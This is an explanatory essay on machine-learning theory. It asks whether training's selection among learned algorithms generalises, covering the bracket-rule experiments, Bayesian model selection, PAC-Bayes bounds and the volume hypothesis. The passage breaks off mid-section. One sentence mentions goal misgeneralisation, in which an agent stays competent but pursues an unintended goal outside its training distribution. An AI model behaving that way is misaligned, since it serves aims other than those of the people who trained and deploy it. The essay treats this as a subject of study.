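# Does Selection Among Learned Algorithms in Training Produce Behaviour That Generalises?

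## What is selected in training, and what counts as generalising

A neural network is a mathematical function with many parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. Training usually starts from random values, runs the network on examples, and measures the errors with a loss, a single number that falls as the outputs get closer to the desired ones. Gradient descent calculates which small change to all the parameters would lower the loss fastest, makes that change, and repeats this many thousands of times. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, so the method is usually called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Reinforcement learning uses much the same method when nobody can supply the right answers in advance. The network acts in an environment, such as a video game, a reward scores the results, and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely.

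Large networks have so many parameters that a vast number of settings fit the same training examples, and two settings that fit equally well can behave very differently on new inputs. Statisticians, machine-learning researchers and people worried about AI safety have all studied why training ends at one setting rather than another, and whether that setting will keep working outside the training data. Their tools range from Bayesian statistics to comparisons with biological evolution. They often describe training as selection among learned algorithms, where a learned algorithm is the procedure a trained network carries out, as distinct from the procedure that trained it.

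### Parameters, functions and algorithms

The parameters are the network's numbers, the function is the complete pairing of inputs with outputs that those numbers produce, and the learned algorithm is how the network gets from input to output. Many parameter settings give the same function, which Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, treat as normal for deep networks. For example, swapping two units inside a layer, along with their connections, leaves every output the same.

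Different algorithms can also compute the same function. One example is modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two ways in which networks do it, both of which start by placing the numbers on a circle. The "clock" algorithm stays on the circumference and has to multiply its inputs together. The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle, and works out which slice that point is in. This requires only absolute values, which standard network layers can compute easily. A later analysis, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), finds that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a method for identifying a number from its remainders. Whether they count as using one algorithm or two therefore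 depends on how detailed the description is.

That sort of difference is harmless for generalisation, since the algorithms give the same answers on every input. Algorithms that agree on every training input but differ on other inputs are a problem. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) give a very clean example in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to label strings of brackets true or false. Two rules fit the training labels. Equal-Count accepts any string with as many closing brackets as opening ones. Nested also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. They left every string on which the rules disagree out of the training data.

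| String | Equal-Count | Nested | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | true | true | yes |
| `()))` | false | false | yes |
| `))((` | true | false | no |

They trained 270 networks on a million such strings, varying the depth, the random seed, the number of attention heads per layer and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kind used in training. On a thousand strings of the excluded kind, the networks fell into clusters, one following Equal-Count and another following Nested. One-layer networks never learned Nested, while two- and three-layer networks could learn either rule, depending on the settings and the seed. Weight decay pushed two-layer networks towards Nested but one- and three-layer networks towards Equal-Count, so it is hard to call either rule the simpler one.

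A third cluster consisted of some one-layer networks, all trained without weight decay, that accepted an excluded string if its first bracket was an opening one and rejected it otherwise. That rule mislabels half of the false strings in the training data, so these networks cannot have been using it there. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early in training and that the networks suppress it only on familiar strings. If they are right, a learned algorithm can combine different rules, and studying how it works on familiar inputs may not reveal the rule it follows on unfamiliar ones.

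### Two meanings of "generalises"

Does a network that learned Equal-Count generalise? In the usual statistical sense, yes. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, set out the standard definitions. There is a training distribution $D$, the source of the examples, and both the training examples and the new ones are independent draws from it. For a model $h$, the empirical error $L_S(h)$ is the share of the training sample $S$ that it gets wrong. The true risk is the probability that it gets a new draw wrong:

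$$L_D(h) = P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,h(x) \neq y\,]$$

The generalisation gap is the distance between these two numbers. It is tiny for all 270 bracket networks.

The other sense of generalising concerns inputs or environments from a different distribution. The string `))((` has probability zero under the training distribution, so it does not affect $L_D$, and testing a network on fresh draws from that distribution will never show what the network does with it. Someone also has to decide what the right answer is for such a string, because the training data do not settle it. Li and colleagues scored their networks against Nested, so a network that accepted every excluded string got 0%, but the same network would have got 100% if they had wanted a bracket counter.

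The same distinction applies in reinforcement learning, with environments in place of strings. A new level from the generator used in training is a new draw from the training distribution. On a level built on different principles, which comes from a different distribution, an agent may fail, or it may stay competent but pursue something other than the intended goal. Researchers call the latter goal misgeneralisation.

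### Why no selection rule works everywhere

Even the easier sense of generalisation requires assumptions that the data don't supply. Suppose the inputs are the eight three-bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and training has covered five of them. The other three can be labelled in eight ways, all consistent with the training data. Whatever a learner predicts for one of these three inputs, the prediction is right in four of the eight labellings and wrong in the other four. Averaged over all eight labellings, every learner's accuracy on the unseen inputs is therefore 50%, the same as random guessing.

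David Wolpert proved the general no free lunch theorem in 1996. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) restates it as saying that every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples over all binary classification problems. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives an expected error of $(|Y|-1)/|Y|$ for $|Y|$ possible labels, or 90% for ten. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a version without averaging, in which every learner has some task on which it probably does badly while a different learner does perfectly. A rule such as "choose the simplest model that fits" therefore gains on some problems what it loses on others, so it needs an assumption about which problems the world contains.

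Goldblum and colleagues think the assumption is a good one. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program (in some fixed language) that outputs a given string. Almost all strings are incompressible by this standard. The chance that a random string can be compressed by $k$ or more bits is at most $2^{1-k}$, which for 20 bits is about one in 500,000. A uniform average over problems is therefore almost entirely an average over noise. Real data are much more compressible. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of image and tabular datasets to well below the length that random labels would need.

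They also give a bound that ties simplicity to generalisation. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over samples of size $n$,

$$L_D(h) \le L_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{K_p(h)\log 2 + \log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $K_p(h)$ is, roughly, the length in bits of the shortest program for the model. A model with a short program, relative to the amount of data, cannot do much worse on new draws than it did in training.

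Sterkenburg and colleagues object that description length depends on the language, so a change of language can make a short model long. Bounds like the one above hold for any distribution, but they are tight only when compressible models happen to fit the data, which depends on the problem. This seems right, and it doesn't really conflict with the compression results, which are evidence that compressible models often do fit the data. Even with that evidence, a preference for simplicity still rests on an assumption. The bound also gives no guarantee for inputs from a different distribution.

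### Networks that could have memorised

Before deep learning, textbooks explained generalisation in terms of capacity, which is how flexibly a class of models can fit arbitrary labels. If the capacity is small and the sample is large, training error is close to true risk for every model in the class at once, so it hardly matters which of the well-fitting models training picks.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that this explanation could not account for the networks people were using. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, replaced every training label with a random one, and trained standard networks on the result. An Inception network with about 1.65 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels but 9.78% on test images, about what guessing would achieve.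 With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training, and it scored 85.75% on test images without any of the usual methods for preventing overfitting. Adding two of those methods, random cropping and weight decay, raised the test score only to 89.05%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a related network fitted 95.20% of a million random labels drawn from a thousand classes. Training on random labels took longer than training on true ones, but only by a small constant factor.

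A network that can fit anything could have memorised the true labels too. Zhang and colleagues note that many models fit the training data but generalise badly, so the set of functions a network can express does not explain why training arrives at a good one. Their results suggest that architecture is part of the explanation. A plain network with three layers of 512 units, and slightly more parameters than the Inception network, also fitted the true labels perfectly without regularisation, but it scored only 52.39% on test images. That was 33 points lower than Inception, which had the same training data and training score.

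Sterkenburg and colleagues recount that Belkin and co-workers extended the finding in 2018, reporting that kernel machines, an older and mathematically simpler method, can also fit their training data perfectly and still generalise. A year later, Belkin and co-workers described double descent, in which test error first rises as models approach the size needed for a perfect fit and then falls again as they grow past it. In most explanations since then, including those in 2025 papers by Wilson and by Mingard and colleagues, training favours simple models among those that fit. Sterkenburg and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that it is still unexplained why the simple models should be the ones that generalise.

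### What "selects" can mean

To say that training "selects" a model can mean several different things. In Bayesian statistics it means weighting. One starts with a prior, a weight for every parameter setting before any data, and ends with a posterior, the weights after the data. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, write the posterior probability of a region $U$ of the whole parameter space $W$ as

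$$p_n(U) = \frac{Z_n(U)}{Z_n(W)}, \qquad Z_n(U) = \int_U e^{-n\ell_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

where $\varphi$ is the prior and $\ell_n$ the average loss on $n$ examples. A region gains weight if its settings fit well, and also if it contains a lot of settings that fit well. The same integral taken over a whole model is its marginal likelihood, or evidence. Every setting with a nonzero prior keeps some weight, however small.

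Gradient descent adjusts a single network. With step size $\eta$, the update is $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\nabla\ell(w_t)$, which uses only the slope of the loss at the current weights. Evolutionary methods, like natural selection, work with a population. They produce variants, score them, and let the best leave more descendants.

Developers also select when they train several networks and release the one that does best on held-out data. Goldblum and colleagues report that this selection overfits very little, even with many candidates. But held-out data normally come from the training distribution, and all 270 bracket networks would pass a test on such data, so a developer would have to think of trying `))((` to tell them apart.

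These meanings are easy to confuse. *Optimisation selective versus predictive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, classes gradient descent on Atari games as a selective process, alongside bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics. One commenter objected that gradient descent has no pool of candidates, no acceptance or rejection and no competition. Another replied that you could see it as choosing among all the possible small steps from its current position. That is fair, but those steps are only directions of movement from one half-trained network. Gradient descent never compares a finished Nested network with a finished Equal-Count network and keeps the better one. It is therefore often unsafe to infer that training selected an algorithm because it beat the alternatives. The alternatives may never have come up, or may have had exactly the same loss.

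Bayesian weighting compares whole regions of parameter space, and much theory uses it as a proxy for what SGD will do. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues warn that SGD does not necessarily find the parameters that the posterior makes most probable, and Wang and Murfet call the match a hypothesis rather than a theorem. Wang and Murfet also tested it on the bracket task. They retrained 100 networks on the original data, and most learned Equal-Count. The average accuracy on the excluded strings, scored by Nested, was 0.310. They then used the Bayesian theory to find training strings that should make Nested less likely, which were properly nested except for an extra pair of closing brackets at the end. With more of these strings in the training data, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count and the average fell to 0.004. A second set of strings, meant to have the opposite effect, raised it to 0.497,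 though measurements on the networks showed that it had not worked in the way the theory predicted. Both rules label all the added strings correctly, so the shift cannot have come from one rule scoring better than the other.

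## How Bayesian model selection prefers simpler models

Bayesian statisticians break ties like the one between Nested and Equal-Count by comparing what share of each model's settings fit the data, not only how well its best setting fits. Simple models tend to win this comparison, even if nobody favours simplicity in advance.

### Averaging over the prior

For a model $M$, the likelihood $p(D\mid w,M)$ is the probability that a parameter setting $w$ gives to the data $D$. Multiplying it by the prior $p(w\mid M)$ for each setting and adding up the results gives the marginal likelihood:

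$$p(D\mid M) = \int p(D\mid w,M)\,p(w\mid M)\,dw$$

The marginal likelihood is the chance of getting exactly the data $D$ if you draw a setting at random from the prior and let it generate a dataset. Ordinary training looks for one setting with a high likelihood, whereas the marginal likelihood averages the likelihood over settings drawn from the prior. A model with one setting that fits the data very well and a great many that fit badly therefore scores poorly.

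Bayes' theorem turns these scores into odds between two models:

$$\frac{p(M_1\mid D)}{p(M_2\mid D)} = \frac{p(M_1)}{p(M_2)}\times\frac{p(D\mid M_1)}{p(D\mid M_2)}$$

*Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* (MacKay, 2003) explains why Bayesian model selection can favour a simpler model even if the first ratio on the right doesn't give it better odds at the start. The probabilities that a model assigns to all possible datasets add up to 1. A flexible model can produce many different datasets, so it has less probability to assign to each. If a simple model also predicts data of the kind observed, it will usually have assigned them a higher probability.

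MacKay's example is the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. One explanation is "add 4 each time", and another is a cubic rule in which each number $x$ is followed by $-x^3/11 + 9x^2/11 + 23/11$. Both fit perfectly, but the cubic rule continues the sequence with −19.9 and 1043.8. Suppose the first theory allows any whole numbers from −50 to 50 as the starting number and the step. Only one pair of values produces the sequence, so the marginal likelihood is $1/101^2$, or about 0.0001. The cubic theory has a starting number and three fractions to set, and with similar ranges its marginal likelihood is about $2.5\times10^{-12}$. Even if the two theories start with equal odds, the odds given the data are therefore about forty million to one for the first. He admits that the figure depends on subjective choices such as these ranges, but no reasonable choice would reverse the result.

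### Ten tosses of a coin

A coin makes the arithmetic easier to follow. The fair-coin model has no adjustable parameters, and it gives every sequence of ten tosses the probability $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1/1024. The unknown-bias model has one parameter, the probability $\theta$ of heads, with a uniform prior that treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For a given sequence with $h$ heads, its marginal likelihood is

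$$\int_0^1 \theta^h(1-\theta)^{10-h}\,d\theta = \frac{h!\,(10-h)!}{11!}$$

| Heads in ten tosses | Fair coin | Unknown bias | Favoured model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/1024 | 1/2772 | fair coin, 2.7 to 1 |
| 6 | 1/1024 | 1/2310 | fair coin, 2.3 to 1 |
| 7 | 1/1024 | 1/1320 | fair coin, 1.3 to 1 |
| 8 | 1/1024 | 1/495 | unknown bias, 2.1 to 1 |
| 9 | 1/1024 | 1/110 | unknown bias, 9.3 to 1 |
| 10 | 1/1024 | 1/11 | unknown bias, 93 to 1 |

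With six heads in ten flips, the fair-coin model wins by about 2.3 to 1, even though the unknown-bias model includes the fair coin as a special case and also includes $\theta = 0.6$, which fits better. The unknown-bias model gives each of the eleven possible totals, from zero heads to ten, the same probability of 9.1%. The fair-coin model gives six heads a probability of 20.5% and nine heads only 1%. The simpler fair-coin model therefore wins when the total is near the middle, but it fits nine heads so badly that it loses by about 9.3 to 1.

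### The Occam factor

The flexible model's score relative to a fair coin is the fit of its best setting multiplied by the fraction of that fit that remains after averaging over all biases. With six heads, the best setting is $\theta = 0.6$, which makes the sequence 1.22 times as probable as a fair coin does. Averaging leaves 0.36 of that, and $1.22 \times 0.36$ is about 0.44, so the fair coin is favoured. With nine heads, the best setting makes the sequence 39.7 times as probable as a fair coin does. Averaging leaves 0.235 of that, so the flexible model is favoured by 9.3 to 1.

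MacKay calls the fraction that survives the averaging the Occam factor. For a model with one parameter and one well-defined peak, it is a ratio of two widths:

$$p(D\mid M) \approx p(D\mid \hat w, M)\times\frac{\sigma_{w\mid D}}{\sigma_w}$$

Here $\hat w$ is the best setting, $\sigma_w$ is the width of the range that the prior allows, and $\sigma_{w\mid D}$ is the width of the range that remains plausible after the data. If the prior allows a hundred distinguishable values and the data leave one, the factor is 1/100. The factor is smaller for a model that fits the data only at precise settings than for one that fits over a broad range.

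This measure of complexity differs from counting parameters. If the data hardly narrow a parameter's range, its factor is close to 1, so it adds almost no penalty. A network with millions of parameters can therefore be simple in this sense if most of them can vary without spoiling the fit. MacKay (1991) had already proposed the method for neural networks, to compare architectures and to choose the type and amount of weight decay.

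The same comparison applies to regions of one network's parameter space. If a region that computes Nested and one that computes Equal-Count both fit the bracket data perfectly, the likelihoods cancel and the posterior odds equal the ratio of the regions' prior-weighted volumes. The formula with two widths requires a bell-shaped peak, which large networks generally lack, so researchers who apply the idea to them use the free energy (minus the log of a region's marginal likelihood) and the local learning coefficient.

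### One prediction at a time

The marginal likelihood can also be written as a running score. If the data arrive in the order $D_1,\dots,D_n$, the ordinary rules of probability give

$$\log p(D\mid M) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(D_i\mid D_1,\dots,D_{i-1},M)$$

Each term is the log of the probability the model gives the next data point after updating on all the earlier ones. For the unknown-bias coin, the chance of heads after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses is $(h+1)/(n+2)$. Suppose the coin lands heads nine times and then tails. The model gives the heads probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 9/10, and it gives the tail 1/11. Their product is 1/110, the figure in the table. After nine heads, the data are 51 times as probable under the unknown-bias model as under the fair coin, and the tail reduces that ratio to 9.3.

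*A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (Lyle, Schut and colleagues, 2020) uses this sum to connect the marginal likelihood with how fast a model learns, measured in data points rather than gradient steps. If the loss on each new data point is plotted against the number of points already seen, the area under the curve is minus the log marginal likelihood. A model that predicts well after seeing few points therefore has a small area under its curve and a high marginal likelihood.

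They made the connection precise for linear models. They draw starting weights from the prior, run gradient descent to convergence on the first $i-1$ points, and record the loss on point $i$. Under suitable assumptions, the resulting weights are an exact sample from the posterior. The negative sum of the recorded losses over all $i$ is, up to a constant, an estimate of a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. The bound falls short by the sum of the changes that each new point makes to the posterior. The argument extends to infinitely wide neural networks, which train like linear models.

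If the link held for ordinary networks, it might help explain why gradient descent finds solutions that generalise. Lyle and colleagues tested this on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. Networks with a lower sum of training losses had a lower test loss. When SGD trained a weighted combination of several networks, the ones that generalised better got larger weights. Within a single network, the units in the last hidden layer that predicted better during training also got larger weights. These results are suggestive, but Lyle and colleagues call them preliminary. SGD on a finite network doesn't draw from the posterior, and their theorem about weighted combinations assumes that the models make independent errors, which is a strong assumption for units trained together.

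### Scoring the prior or the trained model

If the six heads in ten tosses came in the order HTHTHTHTHH, the unknown-bias model gave the first tail a probability of 1/3 and the second 2/5, while the fair-coin model gave each 1/2. The unknown-bias model lost because of these early predictions. It predicted the last toss better, giving heads a probability of 6/11 against the fair-coin model's 1/2, and it now gives heads 7/12, or 58%. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the unknown-bias model will predict future tosses better than the fair-coin model, despite having lost.

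Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) argue in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* that this is a general problem. The marginal likelihood measures how probable the data were under the prior. They think it is the right tool for comparing fixed hypotheses, such as general relativity and its rivals as explanations of Mercury's orbit. But somebody choosing between networks wants to know how well each will predict after training, when poor early predictions no longer matter.

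In their simplest counterexample, a model has to learn the mean of a bell curve, starting from a prior of adjustable width. Widening an already wide prior barely changes the predictions after training, but the marginal likelihood keeps falling. They also constructed a model with a narrow prior in the wrong place, which fitted the data badly but had a higher marginal likelihood than a model that fitted well. The same example contradicts the claim by Lyle and colleagues that models which train faster have a higher marginal likelihood. A model can need fewer data points to become accurate and still have a lower marginal likelihood because its first few predictions were so bad. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) avoids the conflict by defining training speed as the area under the loss curve, but this makes the link between training speed and marginal likelihood true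 more or less by definition.

A second counterexample uses curves built from sine waves. Lotfi and colleagues generated noisy data from a curve with nine frequencies and compared a model that allowed nine with one that allowed three. With more than about 50 data points, the nine-frequency model predicted new points better, but its marginal likelihood stayed below the three-frequency model's until there were 297. They then gave the nine-frequency model a prior under which the higher frequencies were likely to be weaker, as they were in the real curve. This barely changed the model's fit to the data but raised its marginal likelihood to about the level of the smaller model's. The extra frequencies had lowered the marginal likelihood so much only because the first prior allowed them to be large.

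They also compared 25 image-recognition networks of different depths and widths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. When the prior kept the weights strongly towards zero, networks with a higher marginal likelihood tended to be more accurate on test images. With weaker priors the correlation became negative, though changing the prior had little effect on accuracy. This experiment is weaker evidence than the first two counterexamples, where the marginal likelihood can be calculated exactly. Nobody can do that for networks like these, so they used an approximation that considers only a single peak of the posterior and penalises networks heavily for their number of parameters.

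The remedy that Lotfi and colleagues propose is to leave out the early predictions:

$$\log p(D_m,\dots,D_n\mid D_1,\dots,D_{m-1},M) = \sum_{i=m}^{n}\log p(D_i\mid D_1,\dots,D_{i-1},M)$$

The conditional marginal likelihood uses the first $m-1$ data points to train the model and scores it only on the rest. When the first 84 of 100 data points were left out of the score, it correctly favoured the nine-frequency model. On the image networks, it correlated positively with test accuracy under both strong and weak priors, although the largest networks, which were overconfident, fitted the pattern less well.

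This is close to cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from training. MacKay had noted years earlier that leave-one-out cross-validation uses only the last term of the sum, averaged over different orders of the data, while the marginal likelihood adds up all the terms. *On Bayesian Model Selection*, an ICLR blog post replying to Lotfi and colleagues, says that the choice should depend on how the model will be used. Something like cross-validation is usually more reliable for a model that stops learning after training, while the marginal likelihood is more relevant for one that keeps learning in use, as a language model does from its prompt. All these scores rank models in the same order given unlimited data, but neural networks may need far more data than anyone has before the rankings agree.

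Neither version protects against choosing the prior after seeing the data. After ten tosses, I could propose a model that predicts exactly the sequence that came up. Its marginal likelihood would be 1, which is 1024 times the fair coin's, but it would be useless for predicting the next ten tosses. Lotfi and colleagues produced a realistic version of this problem. They let a small neural network set the prior's average prediction and adjusted that network to raise the marginal likelihood. The resulting model fitted the 50 training points but made confident, wrong predictions beyond them.

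### PAC-Bayes bounds

A high marginal likelihood can still come with a guarantee. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") limit how much worse a model can do on new draws than it did in training. Lotfi and colleagues give an early one, published by David McAllester in 1999. For a loss between 0 and 1, such as the error rate, it holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over training samples of size $n$, for every distribution $q$ over the parameters:

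$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\,L_D(w) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\,L_S(w) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+\log(n/\delta)+2}{2n-1}}$$

The left side is the true risk, averaged over settings drawn from $q$, and the first term on the right is the training error averaged the same way. You can choose $q$ after seeing the training data, but the prior $p$ must be independent of the data. People often use a bell curve around the trained weights for $q$. $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(q(w)/p(w))$ over settings drawn from $q$, which measures how much $q$ differs from the prior. If $q$ is the prior restricted to a region with a share $V$ of the volume, the divergence is $\log(1/V)$, so a large region gets a better guarantee than a small one. The term with $\delta$ increases the penalty when you require greater certainty, and the whole penalty shrinks as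 $n$ grows.

This requirement is demanding. With 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, and $\delta = 0.05$, a divergence of 1,000 puts the bound about 10 percentage points above the training error. A divergence of 100,000 puts it 100 points above, which makes it vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100%. For a network with 1.65 million parameters, like the Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained, the divergence must average at most 0.06 per parameter to stay below that limit.

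The log marginal likelihood has almost the same structure:

$$-\log p(D\mid M) = \mathbb{E}_{w\sim p(w\mid D)}\left[-\log p(D\mid w)\right] + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(w\mid D)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

As before, the first term is a training loss and the second is a distance from the prior. Germain and co-workers showed in 2016 that, if the loss is bounded, a higher marginal likelihood gives a tighter PAC-Bayes bound on the expected loss of a setting drawn from the posterior. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) offers this result as an answer to Lotfi and colleagues, arguing that a model chosen for its high marginal likelihood will perform well on new data if the Bayesian inference is done correctly.

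That reply is correct, but the guarantee is informative only when the marginal likelihood is high. A low marginal likelihood gives a loose bound, and a model with a loose bound may still generalise very well, as the nine-frequency model did. The guarantee also requires the model to be fixed before anyone looks at the data. Comparing $k$ models adds $\log k$ to the divergence, which is a small increase for a short list. However, tuning a prior by gradient ascent on the marginal likelihood means searching through infinitely many models, and Lotfi and colleagues point out that the guarantee then no longer holds.

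It took a long time to get non-vacuous bounds for large networks. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) recounts the progress. In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy got one for a three-layer network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by searching for the $q$ that minimised the bound. Their guarantee covered a network whose weights are drawn at random from $q$. Later work obtained non-vacuous bounds for convolutional networks with up to 20 layers, and by 2024 there was one for LLaMA-2, a large language model from Meta. But it applied to a compressed version with only two bits per weight, so it may not hold for the original model.

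*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) bounds the generalisation error of a prompt chosen for a task, rather than that of a whole language model. The number of possible prompts is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the prompt's length, so an uninformative prior can still give a vacuous bound. The paper gets useful bounds by using a more informative prior. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies a tighter type of bound to language models that grade examples, and *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends this work to reinforcement learning.

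A non-vacuous bound proves that a network generalises to some extent, but it may not explain why. The tightest bounds for deep networks usually come from severe compression, and Lotfi and colleagues note that this makes the networks generalise worse. Adding parameters typically improves test performance but loosens the bound. If PAC-Bayes complexity determined how well a network generalises, you would expect tighter bounds to accompany better generalisation more often.

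### New draws, same distribution

Like the program-length bound of Goldblum and colleagues, all of these guarantees concern $L_D$ and do not cover inputs from a different distribution. A network that learned Nested and one that learned Equal-Count could have equally tight bounds. The marginal likelihood can favour one of the two rules if that rule takes up more volume, but this depends on the prior and the training strings, not on which rule the developer wanted.

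A Bayesian score can still be useful when the test data differ from the training data. Lotfi and colleagues trained models on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, and tested them on EMNIST, a different collection of handwritten characters. Models tuned with the conditional marginal likelihood made fewer errors than models tuned with the ordinary one. They also estimated head angles more accurately in photographs of new people. But the training and test tasks were related, and no theorem guaranteed that the improvement would carry over. Lyle and colleagues say that their work, like much other work on generalisation, does not consider inputs outside the training distribution. They add that if the training data are biased, a method that improves generalisation within that distribution will tend to reproduce the bias.

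## Whether the parameter space or gradient descent does the selecting

Unlike a Bayesian posterior, gradient descent doesn't weight regions of parameter space by how much of each one fits the data, but it might still tend to end up in the large ones because they are easier to hit. If it does, the make-up of parameter space would explain most of why trained networks generalise, and the choice of optimiser would matter much less.

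Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, argued for this view, and researchers now call it the volume hypothesis. The claim is that, among the settings that fit the training data, the ones that generalise well take up far more volume than the ones that generalise badly. If that is right, you don't need gradient descent to find a good network. You can draw settings at random until one fits, a procedure that Chiang and colleagues call guess and check. In symbols, the hypothesis is that

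$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p}\left[\,L_D(w)\;\middle|\;L_S(w)=0\,\right]$$

is small, where $p$ is the prior over settings, $L_S$ is the training error and $L_D$ is the true risk.

This could be true without explaining why ordinarily trained networks generalise. Typical parameter settings that fit the training data might generalise fairly well, while gradient descent reaches unusual ones that generalise better. The direct tests therefore compare the average test accuracy of randomly drawn networks with that of trained networks.

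### From parameters to functions

Some functions correspond to many more parameter settings than others, and a single artificial neuron is enough to show it. The neuron has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ is above zero and 0 otherwise. If each of the three parameters ($w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$) can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings.

| Function | Settings, out of 27 |
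|---|---|
| always 0 | 12 |
| always 1 | 4 |
| eleven others, such as "copy $x_1$" and "both inputs are 1" | 1 each |
| the remaining three, such as "exactly one input is 1" | 0 |

Only two of the sixteen possible functions are constant, but a random setting computes one of those two 59% of the time.

Suppose the training data require an output of 0 when the inputs are 00, 01 or 10. Thirteen settings fit, of which twelve always output 0 and one computes "both inputs are 1". Guess and check will therefore answer 0 for the remaining input, 11, with probability 12/13. It will usually generalise well if the true function is "always 0" and badly if it is "both inputs are 1". Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) make this point about the volume hypothesis in general in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. Because whether a solution generalises depends on the target function as well as the training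 set, they think the more basic fact is that random parameters are biased towards simple functions. Generalising solutions have a large volume when the target is one of those functions.

Real networks seem to have this bias. Pakman and colleagues report that Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis found in 2019 that the probability that random parameters produce a given function varies by orders of magnitude. It falls roughly exponentially as the function gets more complex. In 2024, Teney and co-workers found that most of the parameter space of an untrained network corresponds to functions of a characteristic complexity, which is often low.

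Mingard and co-workers reported a similar exponential pattern in their 2025 paper on the "inbuilt Occam's razor" of deep networks. When they also moved their networks towards a "chaotic" regime, in which small changes to an input cause large changes in the output, the bias towards simple functions weakened and the networks generalised worse. This is better evidence than a correlation because they changed the bias themselves.

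### Simple functions with little volume

Part of the link between volume and simplicity is just counting. List all the functions that a network can compute, from the largest volume to the smallest. The function in place $k$ has a volume of at most $1/k$, because the first $k$ functions are all at least that large and their volumes cannot add up to more than 1. To identify a function, you only need to describe the architecture and the prior and then give the function's place in the list, which takes about $\log_2 k$ bits. A function with volume $V$ therefore has a Kolmogorov complexity of roughly

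$$K(f) \lesssim \log_2\frac{1}{V} + c$$

or less, where $c$ is the length of the description of the architecture and the prior. A function that fills a thousandth of parameter space needs only about ten bits beyond $c$.

So a large volume implies a simple function, but the converse doesn't hold for the neuron above. "Copy $x_1$" is about as simple as a function gets, yet no more settings produce it than produce "$x_1$ is 0 or $x_2$ is 1". "Exactly one input is 1" is also short to describe, but no setting produces it.

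This is a serious gap, because the usual explanation of generalisation is that real-world targets are simple and so networks will find them. That only follows if simple targets have large volumes, which counting doesn't prove. The architecture clearly matters here, since Zhang and colleagues' Inception network generalised much better than their plain network, although the target was equally simple for both.

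The missing direction does hold for some targets if you measure simplicity by network size instead of program length. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a large network of width $W$ and depth $D$ and a target that a smaller network, of width $w$ and depth $d$, can approximate closely. The networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. You can build the small network into the large one in an enormous number of ways, since many of the extra weights can vary without disturbing the output much. These copies take up so much volume that, given enough data, they dwarf the settings that fit the training examples but generalise badly. With high probability, the error of a randomly drawn fitting network is at most about

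$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n}$$

for $n$ training examples, leaving out logarithmic factors and the numbers of inputs and outputs. Error here means the chance that a prediction misses by more than a fixed tolerance.

A large network with ten layers of 1,000 units has about nine million weights. If three layers of ten units can compute the target, the product $wdWD$ is 300,000, so the guarantee starts to be useful at some multiple of 300,000 examples. That is a lot of data, but a bound based on everything the large network can express would need far more. The theory also covers training sets with some wrong labels, which the random network has to fit along with the right ones. For suitable depths and amounts of data, if a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are wrong, the error is guaranteed to be at most about $W\varepsilon$. With layers of 1,000 units, one wrong label in a thousand makes this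 guarantee vacuous.

### SGD as an approximate Bayesian sampler

Even if simple functions have large volumes, SGD might not choose functions by volume. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this by estimating two probabilities for each function $f$ that fits a training set $S$. One is the Bayesian posterior for networks that fit perfectly:

$$P_B(f\mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

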